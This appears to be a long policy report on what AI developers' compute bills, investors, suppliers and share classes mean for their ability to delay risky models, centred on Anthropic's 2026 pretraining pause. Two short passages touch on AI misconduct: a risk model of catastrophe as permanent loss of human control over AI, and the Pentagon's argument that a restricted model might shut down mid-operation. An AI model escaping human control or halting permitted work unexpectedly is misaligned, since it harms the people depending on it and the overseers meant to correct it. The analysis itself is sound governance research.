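A developer that rents computing under long contracts keeps paying for it during a delay. A rough estimate based on the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026, before listing its shares, is that three months of idle research chips would cost the company several billion dollars, which it could easily afford. Losing customers and its lead would probably do more harm, but that harm is much harder to estimate.

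### Anthropic's income and obligations

Anthropic took in $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026, about 14 times as much as a year earlier. *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives its total computing bill, including computing for customers. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that computing for customers cost $2.4 billion, which leaves about $6.5 billion, or 73% of the bill, for research and other internal uses. Kahn also reports that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research, but this is almost certainly too high because it exceeds the total bill. That figure is probably everything Anthropic spent on research and development, including salaries.

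Anthropic has promised to spend far more in later years. Kahn counts at least $475 billion of future cloud purchases, or up to $750 billion including chip leases. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, finds contracts worth $630 billion, about 70% of which Anthropic can't cancel. These totals seem to differ mainly in how they treat leases and capacity that starts in later years. All of them are now out of date, because the commitments rose to $895.4 billion in the amended filing of early November, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. That is about 13 times what Anthropic would earn in a year if its revenue stayed at the third quarter's $17.0 billion per quarter.

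Some of Anthropic's contracts run for as long as 20 years, but others fall due much sooner. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes deals with SpaceX for up to $120.5 billion of computing through 2029, and five-year leases that will cost another $125.2 billion before interest. Spread evenly, these commitments would cost Anthropic roughly $60 billion a year, compared with its current annualized revenue of $68 billion.

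Anthropic's customers have committed to relatively little future spending. About 80% of first-half revenue came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. In June Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than its second-quarter revenue. It has been offering lower prices to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with minimum payments. Anthropic told investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

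### The rent on idle chips

Over the 181 days of the first half, $6.5 billion is about $36 million a day. But Anthropic's computing bill has grown quickly since then. Epoch AI's estimate of nearly $10 billion for the third quarter implies about $80 million a day, if the share that goes to customers hasn't changed. The table shows what Anthropic would pay for this computing if it all stood idle.

| | At the first-half rate | At the third-quarter rate |
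|---|---|---|
| One day | $36 million | $80 million |
| Six weeks | $1.5 billion | $3.3 billion |
| 90 days | $3.3 billion | $7.2 billion |
| 90 days, as a share of $122 billion in cash | 2.7% | 5.9% |

(The $9.7 billion figure would give $54 million a day, $2.3 billion for six weeks and $4.8 billion for 90 days.)

The $122 billion is Tully's figure for Anthropic's cash and short-term investments. According to *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026), only two companies outside banking, Google and Berkshire Hathaway, had larger cash reserves at the end of June. The November listing then raised $81 billion, though some of that may have gone to existing shareholders, because the prospectus allowed them to sell their own shares alongside the company. Anthropic isn't drawing down its reserves either, since in the first half its operations brought in about $3.45 billion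 more than it spent on equipment.

Even the smaller figures in the table overstate what a delay would cost in rent, because Anthropic owes most of the money whether or not it delays. A developer that rented by the week could save money during a delay by giving up chips it didn't need, but a long commitment prevents that. Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term computing in the third quarter, so it could still let some of those contracts lapse during a long delay, though it might struggle to get the capacity back.

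The chips also have other uses. As Gan notes, Anthropic's prospectus describes its computing as "a single, fungible pool", which the company divides among research, model development, customers and internal work. Anthropic also reports that demand has historically exceeded capacity. In the first half, it earned nearly seven dollars of revenue for each dollar of computing for customers. At that rate, it could recover six weeks' rent on all its research chips by moving about 15% of them to paying customers. New customers might pay less than existing ones, and Anthropic warns that some of its leased infrastructure could prove poorly suited to its needs. But a developer with customers waiting would probably lose little on the chips themselves.

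Most research can also continue while one training run is delayed. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. If Anthropic's share were the same, a six-week delay would free about $150 million worth of computing at the first-half rate, which safety researchers could use.

### Customers and time

Besides the rent, a delay costs the developer revenue that the next model would have earned. If a new model raised Anthropic's sales by 20% from their third-quarter level, a six-week delay would cost about $1.6 billion in revenue. Anthropic would save some of the cost of serving those customers, and it might earn part of the revenue later. But if every later model were also six weeks late, it would never make up the loss.

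A delay could be much more expensive if a rival released a better model in the meantime. If customers moved a tenth of Anthropic's business elsewhere for a year, Anthropic would lose about $6.8 billion in revenue, more than four times the rent on six weeks of idle computing capacity at first-half rates. Customers could leave quickly because they pay by usage. Anthropic's computing commitments matter more to this loss than to the rent on idle capacity, because it would still have to pay for capacity it had reserved in expectation of growth.

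A delay also forgoes more progress when development is speeding up. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). At that pace, waiting six weeks forgoes as much progress as waiting twelve weeks would have a year ago. A rival speeding up in the same way would also make more progress in those six weeks than it would have a year ago.

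Anthropic's plans to buy its own hardware may further raise the cost of a delay. It spent only $482 million on equipment in the first half of the year, because its suppliers bought most of the chips, but it now intends to buy the chips for some data centres itself. New chips offer about 49% more performance per dollar each year, so a developer that leaves its own chips idle for 90 days loses roughly a tenth of their value.

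Sharma wants boards to work through these costs before they approve a launch. The finance chief would model a 90-day delay and show which computing bills would continue, what the company would still owe its customers, and how the delay would affect its cash, its forecasts to investors and its staff's pay. The 90 days are a stress test, not a recommended length for every delay. The aim is to find out whether using a safeguard would cause a financial crisis. If it would, the company is unlikely to use it, whoever has the authority to order a pause.

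A developer's ability to wait depends less on the size of its computing bill than on how much of that bill its customers already cover. Anthropic would pass the cash part of the test. At the first-half rate, 90 days of idle research chips would cost it about five weeks of revenue. For the Chinese developer Z.ai, based on its accounts for the first half of 2025, the same delay would cost about 20 months of revenue, because it earned so little compared with what it spent on research computing. Z.ai's bill was only about $1 million a day, but it would have had to pay almost all of it with investors' money.

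The test is harder to apply to forecasts and pay. A company can calculate its rent exactly, but it has to guess how many customers would leave because of a delay, and managers who want to launch have a reason to guess high.

### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November, a month after Anthropic filed its prospectus, Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. Amodei wrote that Anthropic wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. It would use the delay mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to make the model's behaviour follow human intentions more closely. He said that no incident had prompted the delay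 and that Anthropic would extend it if progress by January was too slow.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A delay that long would halve a three-month lead. He put Chinese models 6 to 12 months behind, so they would be a less immediate threat.

Some of Anthropic's other steps may have cost it more. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company stopped general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, which delayed some launches. A delayed launch reduces sales immediately, whereas a delayed training run affects them only from when the model would have been ready. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff from building capabilities to alignment, security and safeguards, and was now moving more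 than 100 others, including several of its most senior capabilities leads.

Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement. Other news may have moved the price, so the rise doesn't prove that investors welcomed the delay, but they are very unlikely to have expected it to seriously damage the company.

They may have been right, because the delay does little to slow Anthropic down. Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, it pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Research and development continue during the six weeks, so Anthropic can work on better methods and use them when pretraining starts. For the same reason, Anthropic gives up little by delaying. If it had stopped all its research for six weeks, it would have lost far more ground to its rivals, and dangerous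 capabilities would have arrived later.

The estimate doesn't cover everything the delay was meant to achieve. If Anthropic uses the time to protect its weights, the next model will be harder to steal, even if it becomes dangerous on almost the same date. Nobody has published an estimate of how much safer six weeks of such work would make the model.

One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and planned to spend the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that if Anthropic had made such a public statement as cover for racing ahead, an insider would probably expose it. Outsiders would need Anthropic's original training schedule to settle the question, because the delay cost the company nothing if it had never planned to start in November.

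### Whether customers or research should give up the chips

A developer could also make room for safety research without delaying any particular run. Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* works out whether the chips for it should be taken from serving customers or from capability research. It uses the 18-month scenario from Gan's race model, including the 75% risk at full speed. A regulator tries to minimize the chance of a catastrophe, defined as a permanent loss of human control over AI, while limiting how much service customers lose and how late any capability can arrive.

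The danger at any moment is

λ = [h(F) + k(F)·Ḟ]·e^(−S),

where F is the AI's capability, Ḟ is how fast capability is growing and S is the stock of safety knowledge. The first term, h(F), is the danger per month of having an AI of that capability. The second is the danger of making it more capable, which depends on how far capability rises and not on how long the rise takes. Safety knowledge reduces both, and raising S by about 0.69 halves all later danger. Adding up λ over the whole period gives H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). The baseline probability of 75% corresponds to an H of about 1.39.

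If the chips come from customers, every capability still arrives on time. If they come from capability research, progress slows. Safety knowledge then has longer to build up before each new level of danger, but the developer also spends more months at each level, which adds to the first kind of danger. In the baseline the benefit outweighs the added danger, so a chip taken from research lowers H about 25% more than a chip taken from customers.

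But slower research also hurts customers, who wait longer for better models and for the research chips that could serve them once capability research is finished. Gan's answer therefore depends on the share of the developer's computing that customers could use at that point. If it is above 63.5%, a late finish hurts customers so much that they do better to give up chips now. If it is below 63.5%, capability research should give up some chips as well.

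Taking chips from customers lowers H by 0.084 for each unit of service they lose. Taking chips from research lowers H by 0.062 if customers could use all the capacity that research later frees, but by 0.111 if they could use none of it.

In Gan's main scenario, customers give up 11.5% of the service they would have received over the 18 months, about two months' worth. The developer does most of the extra safety work early, when what it learns can still protect against most of the danger. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, without delaying any capability. If the probability at full speed is instead 25%, it falls to 14%. Cutting capability research as well would lower either probability by less than one more percentage point.

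The answer changes if customers lose about a third of their service instead of 11.5%. Each remaining chip is then worth so much to them that research becomes the cheaper source of computing, however much they could use later.

The answer changes again for a developer that spends more than about 64% of its computing on research. Gan finds that such a developer should take chips away from capability research even if customers could use all the chips this frees. Anthropic seems to be above that threshold, since at least 73% of its computing spending goes to something other than paying customers. But some of that spending is for safety research and internal use, and Gan also gives a higher upper limit of 38% for the customers' share, which would leave 62% for everything else and put Anthropic below the threshold.

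A rough calculation shows why the split matters. Suppose Anthropic moved ten percentage points of its computing into safety research. If customers use 27% of the computing and all ten points came from their share, they would lose more than a third of it. If sales fell in proportion, Anthropic would lose about $6 billion in revenue a quarter. If the ten points came from the other 73% instead, and nearly all of that was used for capability research, that research would slow by only about 7% under Gan's square-root rule.

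Gan's model has no prices, and its regulator can tell the developer what to do. A developer choosing for itself would be reluctant either to take chips from its customers or to slow its research, because it needs its customers' money to pay for the computing it has promised to buy, and it needs its research to keep those customers. Taking chips from customers becomes financially riskier as its commitments grow, so a careful developer under pressure might do better to slow its research slightly, which is easier if its rivals slow down too.

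### Profits from a parent company

Google DeepMind faces the same tradeoff, but its owner is much richer. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate, 90 days of idle research chips would cost less than 4% of the $195–205 billion that Google expects to invest in 2026. Google also has more uses for the chips, since it can move them to its own products or rent them to cloud customers. It already supplies computing to Anthropic, so it could still earn money from a competitor that kept going while DeepMind waited.

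DeepMind also doesn't have to persuade new investors to pay its next bill. Anthropic has at most about $200 billion in cash and new capital to meet commitments of $895 billion, so it has to cover the rest from future sales or further fundraising. A delay that hurt its growth could make both harder.

At its current value, Anthropic could still raise money cheaply after a setback. If it needed $50 billion at a valuation of $1.75 trillion, investors would receive about 2.8% of the company. If a delay had cut its value by 30%, they would receive about 3.9%. A developer worth $10 billion that needed $5 billion would give up a third of the company, or 42% if its value had also fallen by 30%. Among developers that depend on new capital, caution is therefore much more expensive for small ones than for those that investors already value highly.

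Anthropic also has a problem that DeepMind doesn't, because its main cloud suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, compete with it and own shares in it. Forlini reports that Anthropic has warned that these suppliers could put their own computing needs first. If Anthropic gave up capacity during a long delay, it might have to ask its competitors for the chips back.

A rich parent company may still oppose a delay. DeepMind has to compete with Google's other businesses for chips, and Google's shareholders can object to a delay just as Anthropic's can. Being able to afford a delay also doesn't give DeepMind a reason to want one. According to Constantin, the day before Amodei announced Anthropic's delay, Google DeepMind credited the latest leap in its Gemini models to self-improvement, the process that Amodei wants the law to slow down.

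## What cloud companies, state funds and shareholders can demand

A developer without a parent company like Google has to get its chips and money from outsiders, who may want something in return. Some get votes or write conditions into contracts. Others have few formal rights but can still influence a developer that needs more chips or money from them.

### Cloud companies and chipmakers

Cloud companies rent computing to AI developers, sell the developers' models to their own customers, and buy shares in the developers, who sometimes spend that money on renting computing from them. In January 2025, staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American competition regulator, published a study of three such partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The three cloud companies had invested more than $20 billion in total, and all were also building their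 own AI models.

The partnerships gave cloud companies, to varying degrees, "certain consultation, control, and exclusivity rights", as quoted in *FTC flags potential antitrust risks in big tech, AI partnerships* (2025). FTC staff also found that the cloud companies had access to sensitive technical and business information that others might not be able to get. The staff were studying competition, but these rights also matter for caution, because a partner with a right to be consulted may hear early about a developer's delay and can take advantage of it if the partner sells a rival model.

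Anthropic's partners Amazon and Google have large stakes in it but no votes. When the company listed, Amazon owned 14.6% and Google 13.4%, according to Lichtenberg (2026), *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*. At the offer price, their shares were worth about $308 billion. Amazon also holds notes that would raise its stake to 23.6% if it converted them all into shares, but a cap that it chose not to waive prevents this.

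Cloud companies have more influence as suppliers and sellers. Anthropic has promised to pay Google at least $121.3 billion by July 2033 and Amazon at least $110 billion by April 2036, however little computing it uses. From January to September 2026, about 44% of Anthropic's revenue came from customers who buy Claude through cloud marketplaces, four times their share in 2023. The cloud company keeps a fee on each sale and can see some of Anthropic's prices.

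It's unclear whether Amazon and Google would support or oppose a pause by Anthropic. They would still collect their minimum payments, so as cloud providers they have little reason to oppose one. As shareholders and sellers, they would lose something if the pause hurt Anthropic's growth, but Google might sell more of its Gemini models while Anthropic waited.

Some financing contracts discourage developers from delaying a release. Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Delaying or withholding a model could therefore cost Anthropic some of Google's money as well as sales. Anthropic blacked out the targets in the published contract, so outsiders can't tell how close it is to missing one. It has enough cash to do without the $30 billion for a while, but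 a delay would be much harder for a developer with a similar clause and $5 billion in the bank.

Broadcom, which designs and supplies AI chips, has agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion, which Anthropic can use only to rent chips from Broadcom. The interest is 9% a year, or 13% on notes issued during what the contract calls a "Breach Period", and Broadcom adds it to the debt each quarter instead of collecting cash. A full $42 billion debt would grow by about $3.9 billion in a year at the lower rate and $5.7 billion at the higher one. The loan makes a short delay easier because Anthropic doesn't need cash for this rent while it waits, but it will owe more afterwards.

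Broadcom also bought Anthropic shares in a $26 billion private sale at the time of the listing, along with Google, Microsoft and other chipmakers, including Nvidia. Chipmakers can profit from a careful developer as easily as from a careless one, and Nvidia has invested in Safe Superintelligence, a newcomer founded to put safety first. Chipmakers have more reason to care how many chips a developer will buy than how careful it is. That could still favour less careful developers if caution slows a developer's growth.

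There is no public case of Amazon, Google or a chipmaker using its position to make Anthropic hurry or delay a release. The clearest example of a cloud company using its power over a developer came in 2023, after OpenAI's board fired Altman. Microsoft, which had no vote on the board, helped him return by offering jobs to OpenAI's staff.

### Renting from a competitor

Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX show how much a supplier can matter without owning shares in the developer or lending it money. SpaceX owns SpaceXAI, a rival frontier developer. SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, has called Claude "misanthropic and evil" (IBTimes UK, *'Misanthropic and Evil'*, 2026).

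Anthropic will pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, which it expects in December 2026. That is more than its combined minimum payments to Amazon and Google, which average about $2.3 billion a month. But the SpaceX agreements are much less secure. Either side can cancel one agreement from January 2027 and the other from March, with 90 days' notice, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). The often-quoted total of $120.5 billion is therefore a maximum, and Anthropic could pay far less.

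The clause could make a long pause cheaper. After the fixed periods, Anthropic could give notice, pay about $9.3 billion for the last three months, and save $3.1 billion each month after that. But it might not get the chips back. SpaceX told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, that it could easily find other customers for the capacity because computing is so scarce, or use the chips for its own models.

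SpaceX could also use the clause against Anthropic. SpaceX's accounts show that one unnamed customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, paid it about $5 billion in the third quarter. That is about half of Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's computing bill for the quarter. If SpaceX gave notice as soon as it could, Anthropic might have to replace much of its computing by the end of May.

The investor Chamath Palihapitiya thinks SpaceX could cancel its computing deal with Anthropic during a shortage and offer the same chips at two or three times the price, as IT之家's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026) reports. At double the price, Anthropic would pay $18.6 billion a quarter, more than its revenue in the third quarter. Musk replied that the cancellation clause is a risk for SpaceX too, since its revenue would fall if computing became cheap and plentiful. He had said in May that SpaceX,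 not Anthropic, asked for the short term.

SpaceX isn't publicly known to have asked Anthropic to change its safety practices. If it did, Anthropic's special shares wouldn't protect it, because SpaceX would be making the demand as a company that rents it computing rather than as a shareholder. Anthropic could protect itself better by using more suppliers or by owning its chips, though owning them adds to the cost of waiting (see the previous section).

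### Sovereign funds and state builders

A sovereign fund, an investment fund owned by a state, can supply billions of dollars without also selling chips or competing models. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state investor, joined OpenAI's $6.6 billion round in 2024, whose investors could reportedly reclaim their money if the company didn't reorganise. Later that year xAI raised $6 billion from a group that included MGX and the sovereign funds of Qatar and Oman. Qatar's fund and GIC, a Singaporean sovereign fund, invested in Anthropic's $13 billion round in September 2025. In February 2026 GIC helped lead a round that valued Anthropic at $380 billion, and MGX also took part.

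None of these funds has published a safety condition for its investment. Investors' agreements are mostly private, so such conditions could exist, but a fund that wanted credit for making AI safer would have good reason to publicise them. There is also no public evidence of a sovereign fund pressing a developer to be less careful. The one known condition that a sovereign fund shared in was at OpenAI and concerned the company's legal form.

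Anthropic's decision to take Gulf money is better evidence of what rising costs can do. It had refused Saudi funding in 2024. In July 2025 Amodei told staff in a message that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, although this would "enrich dictators". He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. The Decoder's *Anthropic's CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* quotes the message, which Wired had obtained, and contrasts it with his earlier argument that democracies must set the terms on which powerful AI arrives.

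Amodei estimated that the Middle East had more than $100 billion in capital, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic to Seek Gulf State Investments Despite Ethical Concerns*. That was over ten times what Anthropic spent in 2025. He argued that the company would find it harder to stay at the frontier without such money. He planned to offer purely financial stakes so that the investors would have little influence over its technology.

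This looks like the pressure effect, because within about a year the same Anthropic leaders gave up a scruple about who profits from AI, citing the cost of staying at the frontier. But the message isn't evidence that Anthropic tested its models less or released them sooner.

An investor with a purely financial stake also has some influence if the developer expects to ask it for more money. A fund that put in $1 billion and might put in $5 billion next year can sway the developer without a board seat. Anthropic has less reason to worry about this now than in 2025. Mowshowitz calculates from its prospectus that, before the listing, it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion.

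Some states fund domestic AI developers. Funds owned by Chinese cities, including Hangzhou and Chengdu, invested in Z.ai in 2025. The United Arab Emirates trains the Falcon models at a government research institute, and Saudi Arabia's sovereign fund owns an AI company, Humain. None of these developers has clearly reached the frontier, but a rich state could pay for a frontier model from its budget without having to satisfy investors.

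A state that builds or funds AI can wait longer for a return than a venture capitalist can. That removes one reason to hurry, but states may have others, such as military advantage or independence from foreign suppliers. States can also regulate what they fund. China requires developers to pass a security assessment before they offer many kinds of chatbot to the public. Much of this assessment covers political and other forbidden content, so a developer can pass it without doing much about catastrophic risks.

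### The Pentagon as a customer

The clearest public case of a customer punishing a developer for its restrictions is the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). It later loosened its terms for national security work but kept its bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

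Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives a timeline from the court's opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, ordered that its AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to agree, and Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally found that using Claude in Pentagon systems was a significant supply-chain risk. Three days later the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

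Anthropic said that AI wasn't yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. So at least part of its refusal counts as caution.

The $200 million contract was small for Anthropic, which takes in that much in a little over a day at its third-quarter rate. But Anthropic told the courts that the designation had cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). A loss of $3 billion, for example, would equal about 9% of the company's revenue for the first nine months of 2026.

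The government can do this much damage because it can pressure a company's other customers and its suppliers. Trump banned Anthropic's products across the government, and Hegseth ordered military contractors not to do any business with the company. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX are all military contractors, so the order, read literally, would have cut Anthropic off from most of its computing.

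Hegseth had used two laws to designate Anthropic a risk, so the company sued in two courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation, along with the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. She found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. The Pentagon may still stop buying Claude, but it can't punish Anthropic more widely for refusing its terms (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

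On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted Hegseth's argument that a heavily restricted model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail. The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree. The full court has reversed decisions that favoured the president's side in three major cases since 2018.

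Other parts of the government may want something different. A senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the ban on Anthropic in September despite comments by Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) describes an administration that isn't entirely aligned on the company. Governments can also use their purchases to demand more testing.

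For now, the dispute gives developers a reason to accept the military's terms. Anthropic was able to refuse because it was growing so quickly. A developer that got a third of its revenue from the government and its contractors might have given in within the three days.

### Shareholders after the listing

Anthropic has arranged its shares so that public investors can't outvote its founders. The table is based on Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

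| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and others | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most directors | No |
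| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of outsiders who own no shares in Anthropic. Its job is to help the company balance profit with its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. In July 2026 it appointed its newest member, Ben Bernanke, a former head of the Federal Reserve. The founders' 50.1% of the vote applies to the remaining directors and to most other shareholder votes.

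This protects Anthropic well against a hostile takeover or a campaign by shareholders who want it to stop withholding models. Even if every other voting shareholder agreed, they would have only 49.9% of the vote and couldn't remove the trust's directors. It would be very difficult for a bidder to buy out small shareholders and then drop a costly ethical policy, which Hart and Zingales describe as amoral drift.

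If most of the founders leave, their special share will disappear. The directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, which also makes a takeover harder, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article.

The structure is much weaker against the company's own leaders. Before the listing, the trust could choose four of the seven directors, but one of its seats was vacant in early October (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). The trust's directors therefore lost their majority, since the trust and the shareholders had each chosen three, and the chief executive had the deciding vote in a tie. Anthropic also uses an exemption for controlled companies to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the committee that handles board nominations.

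The trust doesn't normally decide whether to release a model either. Sharma points out that under Anthropic's safety policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is also an executive, make the final judgement on risk assessments and the plans that follow from them. But the board and the trust must both approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' systems make the risk unavoidable. This safeguard is valuable because a developer under competitive pressure is especially likely to use that argument.

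Outside shareholders can rarely enforce the trust's terms, because they must have held at least 10% of the ordinary voting shares for at least a year and must keep them throughout the lawsuit. Judging by Amazon's and Google's stakes, Anthropic has about 13 billion shares, and at least 28% of these have no vote. Ten per cent of the rest would be up to 950 million shares, worth about $79 billion at the offer price, which is nearly as much as Anthropic sold to the public in the offering.

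They have an easier route under Delaware's law on public benefit corporations, which lets holders of $2 million of a listed company's shares sue over whether its directors properly weighed the public benefit. But shareholders can also use the law to argue that the directors neglected their financial interests, so it doesn't consistently favour caution. Members of the public who might be harmed by a disaster can't sue under it.

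Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees lose their special voting shares if they join a competitor, so anyone who left for a rival over a safety dispute would lose those votes. Staff who stay often own other shares, and the founders certainly do, so those who can overrule the trust would profit from a higher share price. They may still care more about safety than outside investors do, and many joined because they cared about it. Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, which would matter if it had to judge whether a particular model was too dangerous.

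Founders control other frontier developers too. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta, Musk holds most at SpaceX, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold just over half at Alphabet, Google's parent. None of these companies has an independent trust that elects its directors for a public purpose. Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) also compares Anthropic with the New York Times, where a family trust elects most of the board. At OpenAI, the Foundation can replace every director. That is formally a stronger power than Anthropic's trust has, but most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board.

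A founder with most of the votes can delay or release a model even if shareholders object. Founder control therefore protects caution only where the founder wants it. It also lets differences between founders persist, since investors can't easily replace a founder, careful or careless.

### Votes against chips

Formal rights are a poor guide to who could force a developer to change course. The outsiders with the most credible threats may be those who have invested nothing in it. Amazon and Google own more than a quarter of Anthropic and supply much of its computing, but cutting it off would reduce the value of their shares, which are worth about $308 billion. The Pentagon had no such stake to lose when it acted. SpaceX would lose a customer if it cancelled, but it says it could easily find another.

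Spare cash can protect a developer from these threats, though votes can't. If SpaceX doubled its price, Anthropic would owe an extra $3.1 billion a month. With $200 billion, it could pay that for a little over five years while looking for other chips. A developer with $10 billion could pay for only about three months, roughly the length of the notice period. It would have to accept almost any terms, including ones that made it less careful.

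Investors can also demand less from a developer that has plenty of cash. SoftBank could make $22.5 billion conditional on OpenAI's restructuring because OpenAI needed the money. Anthropic doesn't need another funding round soon, so its investors have much less leverage over it. That could change as payments for its computing commitments come due, especially if its growth slows.

A developer's reserves relative to its next year's bills may therefore be a better guide to its freedom to be careful than its share classes are. But the founders' votes and the trust still matter when outsiders can't or won't force a decision. Anthropic's leaders could refuse a shareholder who wanted them to release a model they thought dangerous, and keep their jobs. They could also refuse if SpaceX threatened to take back its chips unless they released the model, but they might then have to run the company with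 half as much computing.

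## Whether better-funded developers keep weaker safety commitments

Most of what investors and suppliers ask of AI developers is private, but outsiders can more easily find out how much money a developer has and what it promises the public. If investors favour less careful developers, the best-funded ones should have the weakest safety practices. If the cost of computing puts pressure on developers, their safety commitments should weaken as their computing bills grow.

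### How nine developers score

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades leading AI developers about twice a year. For the *AI Safety Index* published in July 2026, the institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for extreme risks from future AI), governance, and information sharing.

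Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew best. They graded each company against a fixed standard, not against the others, and chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, and averaged them.

The table lists each developer's results alongside its funding. It gives Epoch AI's estimates of computing capacity at the end of 2025, in H100 equivalents, for the five American companies and a rougher indicator of scale for the others.

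| Developer | Score | Grade | Scale | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | 1.19 million chips | Outside investors |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | 1.74 million chips | Outside investors, including Microsoft |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | 1.58 million chips | Google's other businesses |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | 1.00 million chips | Meta's other businesses |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | $312 million spent in the first half of 2025 | Outside investors, including Chinese city funds |
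| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | 380 billion yuan pledged over three years for cloud and AI | Alibaba's other businesses |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 0.65 | F | 0.62 million chips | Outside investors, then SpaceX |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | About $5 million for V3's training run | Began with money from a Chinese hedge fund |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | €1.7 billion raised in September 2025 | Outside investors |

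Well-funded developers can score well. Four of the five American companies take the top four places, although the fifth, xAI, fails. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral have far less money and also score badly. Among the five American companies, those with more computing tend to score higher (the rank correlation is 0.7), but two random rankings of five companies would agree at least that well about 12% of the time.

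This is only weak evidence against a strong selection effect, because the institute mostly chose companies that already had leading models. A careful developer that failed to raise money wouldn't be in the table. Suppose investors turned down eight of ten careful developers and only two of ten careless ones. The two careful developers that got funding might still be the richest companies in the index, even though selection had made the industry much less careful.

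### What else could explain the scores

Developers score higher on some of the indicators for doing things that cost money, such as outside testing, paying people who find flaws, and supporting external researchers. A testing programme that cost $100 million a year would take about 16% of Z.ai's spending at its early 2025 rate, but only 1% of Anthropic's. A rich developer could therefore score higher than a poor one that cared just as much about safety.

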